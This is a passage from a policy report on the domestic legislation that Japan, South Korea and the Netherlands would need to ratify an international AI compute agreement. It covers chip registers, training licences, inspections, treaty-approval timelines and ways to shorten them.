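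South Korea's case shows why access and reporting have to go together. In August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. The IAEA had asked to visit the institute's laser facilities before the protocol took effect, but South Korea had refused. It disclosed the experiment once the protocol obliged it to declare such research. A similar duty to declare chips could reveal a forgotten cluster at a university.

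### What existing AI laws supply

All three countries now have some AI legislation, but it gives their governments few of the missing powers.

Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 mainly encourages development. It sets up a strategic headquarters under the prime minister, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. It contains no penalties, licences or duty to report chips. An official could use it to ask a developer about a training run but not to stop the run.

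South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to what an agreement would need. Developers must assess and reduce risks, and report the results to the science ministry, for models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and meet certain other criteria. If officials suspect a violation, they can demand data and visit the company's premises. This is a start on duty 7, but only Korean officials have this power, and they can use it only to check compliance with the act. The act's compute threshold is 100 times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, and the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won.

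The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in the Netherlands. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and restrict its sale, and it can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

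However, a notice before training finishes is not a licence. The EU act regulates models that companies put on the European market, but it does not cap training, register chips or provide for inspectors from outside the EU. If the Dutch parliament required licences for training models sold across the EU, developers could argue that the EU had already settled the conditions for selling them. An EU amendment would be safer for duty 7, unless the Netherlands could justify its licences on national security grounds, which the act leaves to member states.

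Amending these laws might still be easier than starting over, particularly in South Korea, where the act already has a computing threshold and a responsible ministry. Japan has little to amend. Its 1995 chemicals act is a better template, although METI would have to agree with other ministries on who should license training.

### An outline AI statute

The outline below assumes an agreement with the main features of MIRI's draft. It would cover only what export-control law cannot.

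| Part | What it would provide | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | Defines AI chips, clusters and training runs; lets the government set the numbers by order to match the agreement | Japan's 1995 act, Article 2 |
| Chip register | Requires owners to report the type, number and location of chips, and manufacturers to report production and sales | Japan's 1995 act, Articles 15, 21 and 22 |
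| Training licences | Bans runs above the cap, licenses those below it and requires advance notice of smaller ones if the agreement does | Japan's 1995 act, Articles 3, 10 and 24 |
| Inspector access | Admits foreign inspectors to factories, data centres and undeclared sites with a national escort; protects their monitoring devices | Japan's 1995 act, Articles 30 and 31; Dutch bill, Articles 12 and 13 |
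| Trade secrets | Limits what inspectors may copy and who may receive it; punishes unauthorised disclosure | The convention and the Additional Protocol |
| Penalties | Punishes false register entries, obstruction and unlicensed training, with fines related to turnover | EU AI Act for the size of fines |

The first part decides how often the government has to return to parliament. Under Japan's 1995 act, the cabinet lists the chemicals by order, and the list must follow the convention. A similar clause would let the cabinet lower a chip threshold when the agreement changed. In South Korea, Article 75 of the constitution would require the act to define the limits of this delegation more carefully.

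The Dutch bill lets the government designate chemicals before the convention lists them. According to the memorandum, the government may do so once their listing is certain, to avoid delay. An AI statute could let the minister do the same for a new type of chip.

The register also has to cover chips that companies already own. When Japan's controls on specific chemicals began, anyone holding such a chemical had 30 days to apply for a licence, and anyone who did not get a licence had to destroy the chemical. A private owner forced to destroy a cluster worth billions of yen would probably claim compensation, so the statute would do better to require registration and then restrict what the chips could do.

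Each licence would need a clear holder. A chemical company that uses a controlled substance has it on its premises, but a company training a model may rent the chips from a cloud provider. If only the provider needed a licence, it might not know what its customer was running. If only the customer needed one, it could divide a large training run among several providers, each of which would see only part of it. The statute would have to put duties on both and require them to keep matching records.

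Inspector access is easier to draft, but inspectors' powers would change. They might read power meters, inspect logs and rerun part of a computation instead of taking samples. The statute would have to specify whether they could take away copies of code, data or weights, because a copy of a model's weights is the finished product, while a few grams from a chemical plant are usually worth very little.

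The section of an AI statute on trade secrets would probably take the longest to agree on. According to the Dutch memorandum, a state facing a challenge inspection can negotiate the boundaries of the site and shield confidential data and equipment, to prevent inspections from being misused for military or economic espionage. An AI statute could provide for rooms where inspectors examine code without connecting their own devices. In South Korea, it would also have to override the secrecy rule in Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act.

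### Where chips differ from chemicals and uranium

A register of leading AI chips could be more accurate than a national inventory of an industrial chemical that factories make by the tonne, because chips are easier to count. A small number of factories make the most advanced chips, which often carry serial numbers and are expensive enough that owners keep track of them.

Inspecting chips would also reveal less than inspecting a chemical plant. A chemical has fixed properties, so a sample shows whether a plant has made something it should not have. Uranium gives off radiation that inspectors can measure. But the same chips can process medical images or train a forbidden model, and they look the same afterwards. To learn what a chip has done, inspectors need records from its owner or monitoring equipment that they trust, and secure meters built into chips do not yet exist. A law can compel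 a company to hand over its logs, but it cannot guarantee that they are accurate.

The Dutch government estimated in 1994 that 5 to 10 producers and about 150 traders would have to report under its main chemical rules, plus a larger group making ordinary organic chemicals in bulk. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would cover far more owners. Many would have no compliance department, so the 120-day deadline for the first register would be difficult to meet even with a law already in force.

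Industry's attitude may matter most in parliament. The Dutch chemical industry supported a worldwide ban on chemical weapons and told the government that the burden was acceptable. Banning nerve gas cost it almost nothing in sales. A cap on training would restrict AI developers' main product and reduce demand for the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix supply. Governments should therefore expect those companies to contest the definitions and thresholds clause by clause.

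Although almost nobody claims a right to make sarin, universities could object that a cap on computation restricts academic freedom, which the Japanese and South Korean constitutions both protect. Even an unsuccessful objection could affect Japan's bill, because the Cabinet Legislation Bureau would want an answer before the cabinet submitted the bill to the Diet. The government could require a licence only for computing above a high threshold, exempting most academic work. MIRI's much lower threshold, intended to catch secret projects, would make that defence harder.

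## How much time the legislation adds

A new law can take two years to pass without delaying ratification, because the government may need those two years for parliamentary approval of the treaty anyway. Let A be the number of months from signature until parliament has approved the treaty, and L the number of months from the start of drafting until the implementing legislation and any government orders it needs are in force.

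If the government starts drafting only after approval, it can ratify after A + L months, and the law adds its full length, L. If it starts both on the day of signature, ratification has to wait for whichever takes longer. The law then adds

max(0, L − A)

months, which is the difference if the law is slower and nothing if it is not. With A at 20 months and L at 14, the law adds 14 months in sequence and none in parallel. If L rises to 26 months, it adds 26 in sequence and 6 in parallel.

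Officials can also begin work on the legislation before signature, as Japan's ministries do when they agree during negotiations on how to carry out a treaty. A head start of H months reduces the added time to max(0, L − H − A). Officials cannot draft exact definitions and penalties while the treaty's wording is still changing, so the head start cannot be very long.

### The organised-crime convention

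Japan signed the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime on 12 December 2000, and the Diet approved it on 14 May 2003, but Japan did not join until July 2017. It was held up by a clause requiring each party to punish people who agree to commit a serious crime, or who take part in an organised criminal group, even if nobody attempts the crime. Japanese law punished such agreements only for a few offences, such as insurrection, according to the Ministry of Justice in *Crime of Preparation of Acts of Terrorism and Other Organized Crimes*.

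The Japanese government drafted the law before parliament approved the treaty. When the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee discussed the convention on 23 April 2003, the implementing bill was before the same session of parliament, according to the committee's minutes (外務委員会). An opposition member asked why Japan had accepted the clause after telling the other negotiators that punishing conspiracy to commit any serious crime would violate its legal principles. An official answered that Japan had raised this objection before the text allowed states to limit the offence to organised criminal groups.

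The treaty and the bill therefore started at almost the same time, which is the favourable case in the formula. Even so, the versions the government submitted in 2003, 2004 and 2005 all lapsed without a vote, according to The Japan Times' *New name, old conspiracy bill* (2016).

In *国際組織犯罪防止条約の特質と国内実施における問題*, the legal scholar Furuya (古谷) attributes the trouble partly to the organised-crime convention itself. It requires states to change a general principle of their criminal law: how early in the planning of a crime the state may punish someone. Treaties on hijacking or hostage-taking cover acts that are already crimes almost everywhere, so each state mainly has to extend its courts' jurisdiction.

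Furuya also finds that the government's first bill went well beyond what the treaty required. The convention covers only agreements aimed at money or another material benefit. It also lets a state limit the offence to cases involving an organised criminal group, and to cases where somebody has taken a step to carry out the plan. The bill had none of these limits. A campaigning lawyers' association that opposed the bill counted 615 offences to which it would have applied (2005). Amendments proposed in 2006 would have added the last two limits, but the Diet still did not vote.

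The two sides argued about the treaty rather than the bill's excess. Opponents relied on a sentence in the UN's guide for legislators which seemed to say that a state need not introduce either type of offence. Furuya rejects that reading, partly because the French version of the guide clearly means "one or the other". He concludes that Japan needed a new offence, but a narrower one than the government proposed.

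In about 2008, Furuya wrote that a pause in the debate might do some good. The pause lasted until 2016, when the government began preparing a new version of the bill, which it presented as an anti-terrorism law. The government submitted the bill, which covered 277 offences and required both an organised criminal group and an act of preparation, on 21 March 2017. The lower house passed it on 23 May, according to the UN Information Service's *Statement of the Executive Director* (2017), and the Diet completed its passage on 15 June, according to CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms.

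The opposition was still fierce. The Democratic Party (2017), then in opposition, complained that the justice minister kept changing his answers and that the governing parties imposed the committee's schedule. The governing parties had the votes to defeat its motions against the minister in both houses. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the law took effect on 11 July 2017, the same day Japan deposited its acceptance, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The convention became binding on Japan on 10 August, according to the United Nations (2017).

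The bill that finally passed was before the Diet for 86 days, less than 2% of the more than 14 years since the Diet had approved the treaty.

Critics dispute whether Japan needed the law at all. The Ministry of Justice maintains that Japan could not have joined the convention without the new offence. Japan Press Weekly's *Only 2 nations have anti-'conspiracy' laws related to UN anti-crime treaty* (2017), from the Communist Party's press, reports that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe named only Norway and Bulgaria as having passed such a law in order to join. This is weak evidence against the ministry, because many countries already punished either conspiracy or membership of a criminal association and so did not need a new law. If the critics were right, the government's reading of the treaty caused the delay.

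### The cybercrime convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to punish acts such as breaking into computers and making viruses, and to give investigators certain powers over electronic data. Japan signed it on 23 November 2001 and joined on 3 July 2012, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime legislation* (2020). The Diet had approved it in April 2004.

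Again, the Diet was already considering the domestic bills in the year it approved the treaty. The bills would have let investigators ask internet providers to keep communications records for up to 90 days, and opponents feared that private messages would not stay confidential, according to The Japan Times' *Clarifying the cyber crime fight* (2004).

The government then put the changes for the cybercrime convention into the same bill as its most controversial proposal, the conspiracy offence. The bill, of October 2005, also contained tougher penalties for obstructing the enforcement of court orders. The Diet ended its session in June 2006 without voting on the bill and carried it over, according to the Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2006* (2006). A year later Japan still could not join the convention because the Diet had not passed the domestic legislation, according to the ministry's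 *White paper on crime 2007* (2007).

The government eventually separated the computer-crime provisions from the conspiracy provisions. In June 2011, six years before the conspiracy law passed, the Diet passed a law on information processing alone, which allows up to three years in prison for creating or deliberately spreading a virus. Bundling probably delayed the cybercrime convention by several years, but it is impossible to tell how many, because privacy and free-speech advocates also opposed the 2011 law (*Japan to fine or jail computer virus creators*, 2011).

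The new crimes took effect on 14 July 2011, but the new investigative powers did not take effect until 22 June 2012, according to the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*. Japan deposited its acceptance 11 days later. L therefore has to run until the law is in force, because counting only to the vote would miss about 12 months.

### The intervals

The table also includes two other treaties. One is a protocol on migrant smuggling that supplements the organised-crime convention. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' published text (2017), the Diet approved the protocol on 8 June 2005, and Japan accepted it and the convention on the same day. The other is the high-seas agreement, which Japan joined without new legislation.

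| Treaty | Signature | Diet approval | Implementing law | Japan joined | Signature to approval | Approval to joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised crime | 12 December 2000 | 14 May 2003 | Passed 15 June 2017, in force 11 July 2017 | 11 July 2017 | 29 months | 170 months |
| Migrant smuggling | 9 December 2002 | 8 June 2005 | Same law | 11 July 2017 | 30 months | 145 months |
| Cybercrime | 23 November 2001 | April 2004 | Passed June 2011, fully in force 22 June 2012 | 3 July 2012 | 29 months | 99 months |
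| High seas | None (adopted June 2023) | 23 May 2025 | None | 12 December 2025 | 23 months from adoption | 7 months |

Japan took almost seven months to join the high-seas agreement after the Diet had approved it, even though it had no law to wait for. Some of the wait in the other cases would therefore probably have happened anyway. Subtracting seven months leaves about 163 months (roughly thirteen and a half years) for the organised-crime convention and 92 months (roughly seven and a half years) for the cybercrime convention. These are upper estimates of how much time the missing laws added.

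The second-last column matters just as much for an AI agreement. Japan took about two to two and a half years to get Diet approval for each of these treaties, before any delay over legislation. The chemical weapons convention took 27 months, and its implementing act passed shortly before the Diet approved the convention, so the act added nothing to A. If an AI agreement moved at this pace, officials who began drafting the law at signature would have about two years to finish before it caused any delay.

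### Treaties and bills in the Diet

Japan's lower house can prevail over the upper house on a treaty with an ordinary majority, because Article 61 of the constitution applies the budget rule to treaties, as Seta notes.

Japan's lower house needs a two-thirds majority to override the upper house's rejection of a bill, which is 310 votes if all 465 members attend. If the upper house doesn't act on a bill, the lower house must wait 60 days before it may treat the inaction as a rejection, and it then needs the same two-thirds majority to pass the bill. The wait for a treaty is 30 days.

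Treaties and bills also face different deadlines. Suppose a session ends on 20 June and the opposition controls the upper house. A treaty that the lower house approves by 21 May will pass before the session closes, even if the upper house never discusses it. The implementing bill would have to leave the lower house by 21 April, and the government would still need 310 lower-house votes in June to pass it. If the government had only 250, the bill would fail, and the government would not ratify the AI agreement the Diet had approved, because its practice is to pass the necessary legislation first.

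This exact deadlock did not cause the long waits in the table. The conspiracy bills of 2003 to 2005 lapsed without a vote, and in 2017 the governing parties had majorities in both houses. An opposition can stop a bill without controlling the upper house if the government is unwilling to spend the session fighting for it. When the session closes, the bill dies or the Diet carries it over.

### How fast the Diet amends FEFA

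Most of the changes that Japan might need in its export-control law would be amendments to FEFA, which the Diet amended in 2026. On 7 January, an advisory council to the Ministry of Finance published a report on reforming the act. The Diet passed the amendment 142 days later, on 29 May, according to The National Law Review. The government promulgated it on 5 June, and it must take effect within a year, according to Mondaq. The process can take up to 17 months from the report to full effect, not counting the council's deliberations.

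The 2026 amendment concerns foreign investment in Japan. It extends the screening rules to some purchases of foreign companies that own shares in Japanese ones, and it requires the ministries to consult the prime minister and the foreign minister about difficult cases. It left several important definitions to cabinet and ministerial orders, which officials still had to write between the amendment's promulgation and the date it took effect.

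Part of FEFA's investment chapter could speed up the drafting for an AI agreement. The act's treaty power would not cover computing power rented to a foreign company's Tokyo subsidiary, because the subsidiary counts as a resident. Under the investment rules, however, a Japanese company counts as a foreign investor if non-residents hold at least half of its voting rights, directly or indirectly, and the 2026 amendment extends the rules to more domestic companies with ties to foreign investors. Drafters could reuse this test instead of writing a new one.

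An earlier amendment, which the Diet passed in 2009, is closer to export control. The licensing rule for technology had covered only deals between residents and non-residents. The amendment widened the rule to its present scope and added METI's power over e-mails and storage devices (Westlaw Japan's comparison of the old and new texts, 2009).

In 2009 the Diet also raised the maximum prison term for unlicensed exports from five years to the present seven, or ten in the most serious cases. It added a chapter requiring exporters to follow compliance standards that METI sets. An amendment for an AI agreement would probably similarly widen licensing, increase penalties and add new duties for companies.

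The government promulgated the 2009 act on 30 April and brought most of it into force on 1 November, 185 days later. The compliance standards followed on 1 April 2010, 336 days after promulgation, probably because companies needed time to set up their procedures. The act allowed the cabinet up to a year, as the 2026 act does. Six months is therefore a reasonable assumption for changing the licensing rules, and a year for duties that companies have to prepare for.

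### An agreement signed in October

Suppose states sign an AI agreement on 15 October 2027 and Japan treats it as urgent. The ministries have followed the negotiations closely, so the translation and the legal review are ready for the ordinary Diet session, which opens in January and normally ends in June. The Diet approves the agreement at the end of May 2028, seven and a half months after signature.

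In the first version, the agreement covers only exports of chips, equipment and technology, and Japan can carry it out by government order. The cabinet amends its orders straight after the vote and gives exporters three months' notice, about as much as it gave before the list change of November 2025. The rules take effect on 1 September 2028, ten and a half months after signature.

In the second version, the agreement also requires a chip register, access for inspectors and limits on training, so Japan needs a new statute. The ministries publish an outline in early January, as the advisory council did in 2026, and the Diet passes the bill in the same week as the treaty. The government promulgates it a week later. If the statute takes effect after six months, Japan is ready in early December 2028 and the law adds about three months. If companies need a full year, it adds about nine months.

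That is optimistic, because the ministries would first have to settle who was responsible for training runs. If the bill missed the 2028 session and passed at the end of May 2029, it would take effect in early December 2029 and add about 15 months. The government could recover some of that time by calling an extraordinary session in the autumn. Each further ordinary session missed would add another year.

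The table compares South Korea and the Netherlands using the same assumption about approval for both. Its "months added" column applies the formula, except that A also includes the time for any government orders the agreement would need anyway.

| Route | Rules in force | Months after signature | Months added by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, orders only | 1 September 2028 | 10½ | None |
| Japan, new law in the same session, effect after six months | Early December 2028 | 14 | About 3 |
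| Japan, new law in the same session, effect after a year | Early June 2029 | 20 | About 9 |
| Japan, new law one session later, effect after six months | Early December 2029 | 26 | About 15 |
| South Korea, ministerial notice only | Late July 2028 | 9 | None |
| South Korea, amended act and new decree | December 2028 to January 2029 | 13½ to 15 | About 4 to 6 |
| Netherlands, minister's list and Commission's list | June 2028 | 7½ | None |
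| Netherlands, new Dutch act passed with the approval act | June 2028 | 7½ | None |
| Netherlands, amended EU regulation | October 2029 | 24 | About 16½ |

The Korean rows are based on recent practice, with seven weeks to revise the public notice and six months for an amended act to take effect. The higher figure allows for the decree coming seven weeks after the act takes effect, as it did in 2024. If the ministry had the decree ready on time, the law would add about four months.

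For exports alone, the Netherlands would be ready first, because the minister's list can take effect the day after publication and the Commission could update the EU list while the Dutch parliament considered the agreement. The Dutch parliament could also pass a register law together with the approval act, as it did for chemical weapons in 1995. The EU estimate is the weakest in the table because it assumes, without a comparable case to support it, that the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council could agree on controls over repairs and remote computing within two years of signature.

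All these results depend on quick approval. At the pace of the older treaties, the Diet would not approve the agreement until the spring of 2030, about 31 months after signature. Even the slowest Japanese law in the table, which took 26 months to come into force, would then add no time. A new statute delays an urgent agreement more than a routine one, because governments that hurry the treaty through parliament leave less time to write the law.

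### Whether the law is the cause

The evidence is mixed on whether changing the law before ratifying caused Japan's 14-year wait over the organised-crime convention. Japan passed a demanding inspection law for the chemical weapons convention without any measurable delay, and it took two and a half years to join the high-seas agreement, for which it passed no law. Japan is also not always slow to join treaties on crime. By November 2025 it was one of only two countries that had agreed to be bound by a later protocol to the cybercrime convention, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

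Political disagreement explains the long cases better. The Diet dealt with the conspiracy bill in 86 days once the government was determined to pass it, but for much of the preceding decade no government had seriously tried. The dispute was over how much power the police should have, and it would have arisen in any country that took the question seriously, whether parliament voted before or after ratification.

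The need for legislation still matters, because in such a dispute opponents can block the treaty by defeating the bill. When METI extended its controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, companies that disliked the change had no bill to defeat. If the cabinet could have created the conspiracy offence by order, Japan would probably have joined the convention in 2003 or soon after, despite the same objections. The need for legislation may explain little of the time officials and committees spend on a treaty, but most of the risk that the treaty stops altogether.

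The cases are too few to give an average. They are all Japanese, and slow cases attract more attention. Nor are they all independent. The conspiracy law allowed Japan to join four UN treaties on 11 July 2017, according to the Ministry of Justice's page on the convention, so counting those treaties separately would make one cause of delay look like four. The cybercrime convention waited partly on the same bill.

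A fair estimate would need the dates of each step for every treaty that Japan joined over several decades, with and without implementing legislation. The cases here show that L can range from less than the time needed for approval to more than 14 years, and that starting the bill and the treaty together does not guarantee that they finish together.

For an AI agreement, the subject of the bill is probably a better guide to the delay than the number of articles. Higher penalties for smuggling chips would resemble the 2009 amendment, and a register of chips would resemble the chemical industry's reports. Letting foreign inspectors read a company's logs and code would be closer to the cybercrime bill, which critics attacked over the confidentiality of communications. A cap on training would be closest to the conspiracy offence, because the state would be punishing conduct that had not yet harmed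 anyone to prevent a danger that part of the Diet might not believe in.

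## Ways to shorten the wait

Several drafting techniques can reduce the amount of new law a government needs before it ratifies, or let companies prepare while other states have yet to ratify the treaty. They usually leave parliament with less control over what the law will eventually require, and none of them will persuade a hostile parliament to pass a bill.

### A law that sleeps until the treaty starts

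A parliament can pass an implementing law that takes effect only on the day the treaty binds the country. Japan did this for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996. According to a handbook by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), Japan ratified it on 8 July 1997, 25 days after the date of the act that amended its nuclear reactor law.

Fukui describes the provisions that have not yet taken effect. Anyone who caused a nuclear explosion would face up to seven years in prison. Attempts would also be a crime, and the offence would cover Japanese nationals abroad. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation, accompanied by Japanese officials, could enter land and buildings in an area the organisation had designated. They could take photographs, measure radiation, monitor earthquakes and collect small samples, by drilling if necessary.

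None of this has ever applied, because the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. As of April 2026, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023, according to JAEA's *包括的核実験禁止条約（CTBT）* (2026).

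A sleeping law, which takes effect only when the treaty does, lets a country ratify without waiting for the law to start. Suppose the Diet passes a chip-register law at the end of May 2028 and companies need six months to prepare. Japan would normally ratify in December. With a sleeping clause it could ratify in June, provided the agreement left at least six months between the last required ratification and entry into force. If the agreement were already in force for other states, Japan's duties would normally start as soon as it ratified, so the clause would save little time.

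A sleeping clause does not help if parliament will not pass the bill. Japan's wait for the organised-crime convention lasted more than 14 years, but its conspiracy law took effect 26 days after the Diet passed it. A sleeping clause could therefore have shortened the wait by at most 26 days.

However, it may make a bill easier to pass, because Samsung or a Japanese equipment maker would probably object less to a law that could not bind it until the treaty also bound the countries where its competitors operate.

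The main drawback is that officials have to keep updating a law they cannot apply. When Japan joined the test-ban treaty, the Science and Technology Agency was responsible for the law's test-ban provisions. The education ministry took over after a government reorganisation, and the current text gives a role to the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

The penalty in Japan's reactor law is also out of date. Since the Diet raised export penalties in 2009, the maximum penalty for causing a nuclear explosion has been the same as for exporting a listed chipmaking machine without a licence. An AI law would go out of date much faster if the act itself contained the computing thresholds, so those belong in orders.

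### Wide powers to act by order

A parliament can also grant powers before anyone knows which treaty will need them, as the Diet did with the treaty power in Article 48(3) of FEFA. A more limited option is to define an act's purpose more broadly than the treaty that prompted it. According to its outline, a 2007 Japanese bill on nuclear terrorism was meant to carry out the UN convention on that subject and other international commitments to punish the same acts. A later treaty on the same conduct would fit this purpose without an amendment, although the act would still cover only the offences the Diet had approved.

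In Japan, an act on computing power could let the cabinet require registration, reports and inspector access as far as necessary to carry out any AI agreement the Diet had approved. This would save no time on the first agreement, because the Diet would still have to pass the act, and members might take longer over an open-ended power than over a fixed list of duties.

Giving the cabinet wide enough powers would save time on later changes, which could be frequent because chips improve every year. If the United States and China imposed an amendment under MIRI's draft, the cabinet could implement it by order and so avoid a breach. But the Diet would then have allowed two foreign governments to decide, in effect, what Japanese companies must do.

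The method works well for thresholds, lists, forms and deadlines, but poorly for a new kind of prohibition, such as a ban on training runs, because an order cannot create the penalty.

### One bill for several acts

An AI agreement could require changes to export-control law, company secrecy rules and AI legislation at once. Japan has changed several laws to implement a treaty before. When it ratified the law-of-the-sea convention, it amended the reactor law, a law on radiation hazards and the law governing its coast guard, according to the Nippon Foundation's *Amendments to laws related to nuclear power regulations*. The reactor law gained rules on dumping radioactive material at sea, inspecting ships, and releasing them in return for a bond.

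A government can put such changes into one bill, so that legislators debate them once and no amendment waits for another. The bill's parts can take effect at different times. A Japanese act of April 2017 amended several nuclear laws, and one part applied on promulgation while others had to start within three months, one year and three years, according to a draft order published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The act did not implement a treaty, but drafters could use the same approach for a chip register and inspections.

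One unpopular part of a bill can hold up the rest, as the conspiracy offence did when the Japanese government put it in the same bill as the cybercrime provisions. A government could put penalties, secrecy rules and the register in one bill and limits on training in another. This would help only if the agreement let states accept the training limits later. Otherwise, a government that changes its law before ratifying would still have to wait for both bills.

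### Export licensing first, inspections later

Negotiators can shorten the wait by giving the treaty's duties different start dates. An AI agreement might require export licences from the day it takes effect, a chip register a year later and inspections a year after that. On the earlier estimates, Japan could be ready for an agreement limited to exports about 3 to 15 months sooner than for one that needed a new statute, so staggering the dates would bring the export controls forward by about that much.

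Domestic law can follow the same order if its drafters keep the duties separate. Japan's chemical weapons act has separate chapters on prohibition, licensing, notification and international inspection, according to its contents list on Japanese Law Translation. After the sarin attack, the government could start the controls on the most dangerous chemicals almost two years before the inspection rules.

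Japan has also carried out part of the test-ban treaty while the rest remains inactive. The Foreign Ministry launched a national system in 2002 to meet Japan's duties in the treaty's worldwide monitoring network, according to *Development of National Operation System of Japan under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), from the Japanese research institute JIIA. Running monitoring stations requires money and staff, but punishing people and letting foreign inspectors onto private land require legal powers, and the provisions granting those powers have never come into force.

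Staging is a problem for a country that changes its law first, because ratification normally means accepting every article, including those that apply later. Japan would risk breaching the treaty if it ratified while the inspection bill was still before the Diet, since the bill might not pass in time. It would be safer to put inspections in a separate protocol, which each state could ratify when ready. States did something similar with nuclear inspections when they added the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, to their existing safeguards agreements.

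Some states might then never accept the protocol. Unless they did, the other parties would have to trust their reports, and the United States or China might refuse to restrict its own companies on those terms. The export controls would still slow the spread of chips, but nobody could check whether a country was using the chips it already had for forbidden training.

### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree in some other way. Unless they agree otherwise, a state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, describes this as useful when a subject is urgent or when states want to build trust.

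Provisional application can start within days of signing. The European Union and the United Kingdom signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021. Provisional application can also last a long time, as states have kept extending some commodity agreements that never entered into force.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is the closest precedent for chips. Its Article 23, analysed in *Article 23* (2021), lets a state declare when it signs or ratifies that it will provisionally apply Articles 6 and 7, which prohibit certain arms transfers and require governments to assess the risks of others. These two articles mostly concern licensing decisions that arms-exporting governments already make. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the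 treaty's parties generally carry out the prohibitions through national laws and policies.

Of the 22 states that used the clause, only Spain and Serbia made the declaration before ratifying, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status list. Spain made it ten months before and Serbia almost 16. The other 20 made it on the day they ratified, so it covered only the gap until the treaty took effect for them. Mexico, one of the 20, told a UN committee in 2013 that it would apply the two articles "on a voluntary basis" until the treaty took effect, in a statement published by the United Nations.

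Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands made no such declaration. Japan accepted the treaty 11 months after signing it, close to the 10.5 months estimated for an AI agreement limited to exports. The comparison is reasonable because Japan's FEFA already covered arms exports. South Korea took 42 months.

Provisional application helps little where a state lacks the domestic power to comply. A state may refuse it, but one that agrees is legally bound to perform the duty in good faith. If South Korea provisionally accepted a duty to admit inspectors without a law to get them into a data centre, it would be in breach months earlier than if it had waited. The International Law Commission warns that the method is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures".

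Negotiators could protect such states by requiring provisional application only as far as national law allows. This avoids the breach, but it commits each government only to what it could already do. It could still bring export controls into force sooner. If Japan had its orders ready when it signed on 15 October 2027 and gave exporters three months' notice, it could start licensing advanced chip exports in mid-January 2028, seven and a half months earlier than the estimate that assumes approval comes first.

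Japan would have trouble using even this version for ordinary phone processors. The treaty powers in Japan's FEFA and South Korea's Foreign Trade Act cover only treaties that the government has concluded, and a company could argue that a provisionally applied treaty has not been concluded. Both governments would probably have to rely on their security powers, which suit advanced chips better than phone processors.

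The Diet might also object. One of the complaints that led to the Ohira criteria was that the government had provisionally applied a cocoa agreement before the Diet approved it.

The Netherlands may benefit most from provisional application. When the EU and its member states join a treaty together because each controls different subjects, they often apply part of it provisionally. The EU could perhaps apply an AI agreement's export articles while the national parliaments considered inspections and training limits. The EU would still have to amend its own regulation before it could control most repairs abroad.

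### Coordination without a treaty

Governments can avoid ratification by agreeing informally on what each will control. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists by consensus, and each applies them under its own law and decides its own licence applications. No parliament has to approve a change to the lists as a treaty.

The three governments can change their export controls quickly because their existing laws allow it. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands extended their controls on chipmaking equipment by order, without having to ratify a treaty.

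Wassenaar's weakness is that it creates no binding duty. A member can license the sale of a machine that another member refused to license, and no international inspector can check where it went. Changes to the control list also require consensus, so one member can block a change even if the other forty-one agree. Russia has blocked changes this way, although some members act together outside the formal procedure.

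China's absence from the Wassenaar Arrangement matters more for an AI agreement than Russia's veto there. Informal coordination among Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States can restrict what China buys, but it gives China no reason to limit its own training runs and may make it less willing to negotiate a treaty it could benefit from. Governments that rely on this coordination until a treaty is ratified would do better to include China early or to promise that the controls will change once the treaty is in force.

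Informal coordination also gives a government no new powers. The ministries could agree to exchange figures on domestic data centres, but they would still depend on companies to volunteer them.

### Parliamentary control

Most of these methods save time by giving parliament less to decide or by asking it to decide earlier. A member who votes for a sleeping law may be approving duties that begin decades later under a different government. With a wide delegation, members approve controls before knowing what those controls will cover. Informal coordination may never come before parliament. The organisers of the 1969 exhibition in Beijing made much the same complaint about COCOM.

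The complaint is stronger for an AI agreement than for most technical treaties. Ministers could receive powers over universities, cloud companies and chipmakers because of a danger that legislators have not yet been able to assess. If a power written for frontier models had loose limits, ministers could later use it to control ordinary computing.

One option is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless parliament renews it. The European Commission's power to change the EU control list has a weak sunset clause, because the power renews automatically if nobody objects. A stricter clause would require a vote to renew it.

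If the Diet let a licensing power lapse under a sunset clause while an AI agreement still bound Japan, Japan would be in breach of the agreement. The clause should therefore end only the government's power to add new controls, leaving existing ones in force until parliament repeals them.

Reporting duties are easier to combine with a treaty. Ohira promised to keep the Diet's committee informed, and an act could make this a duty by requiring the minister to send parliament every new order, the treaty decision behind it and an estimate of its cost to companies. Members would learn what the government was doing in time to question it, but they could not stop an order by themselves.

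Article 10 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFA) lets the government act first and seek the Diet's approval within 20 days. This rule would fit the emergency changes to training limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which could last up to 30 days. If the Diet were sitting, the government would have to ask for approval before a 30-day change expired.

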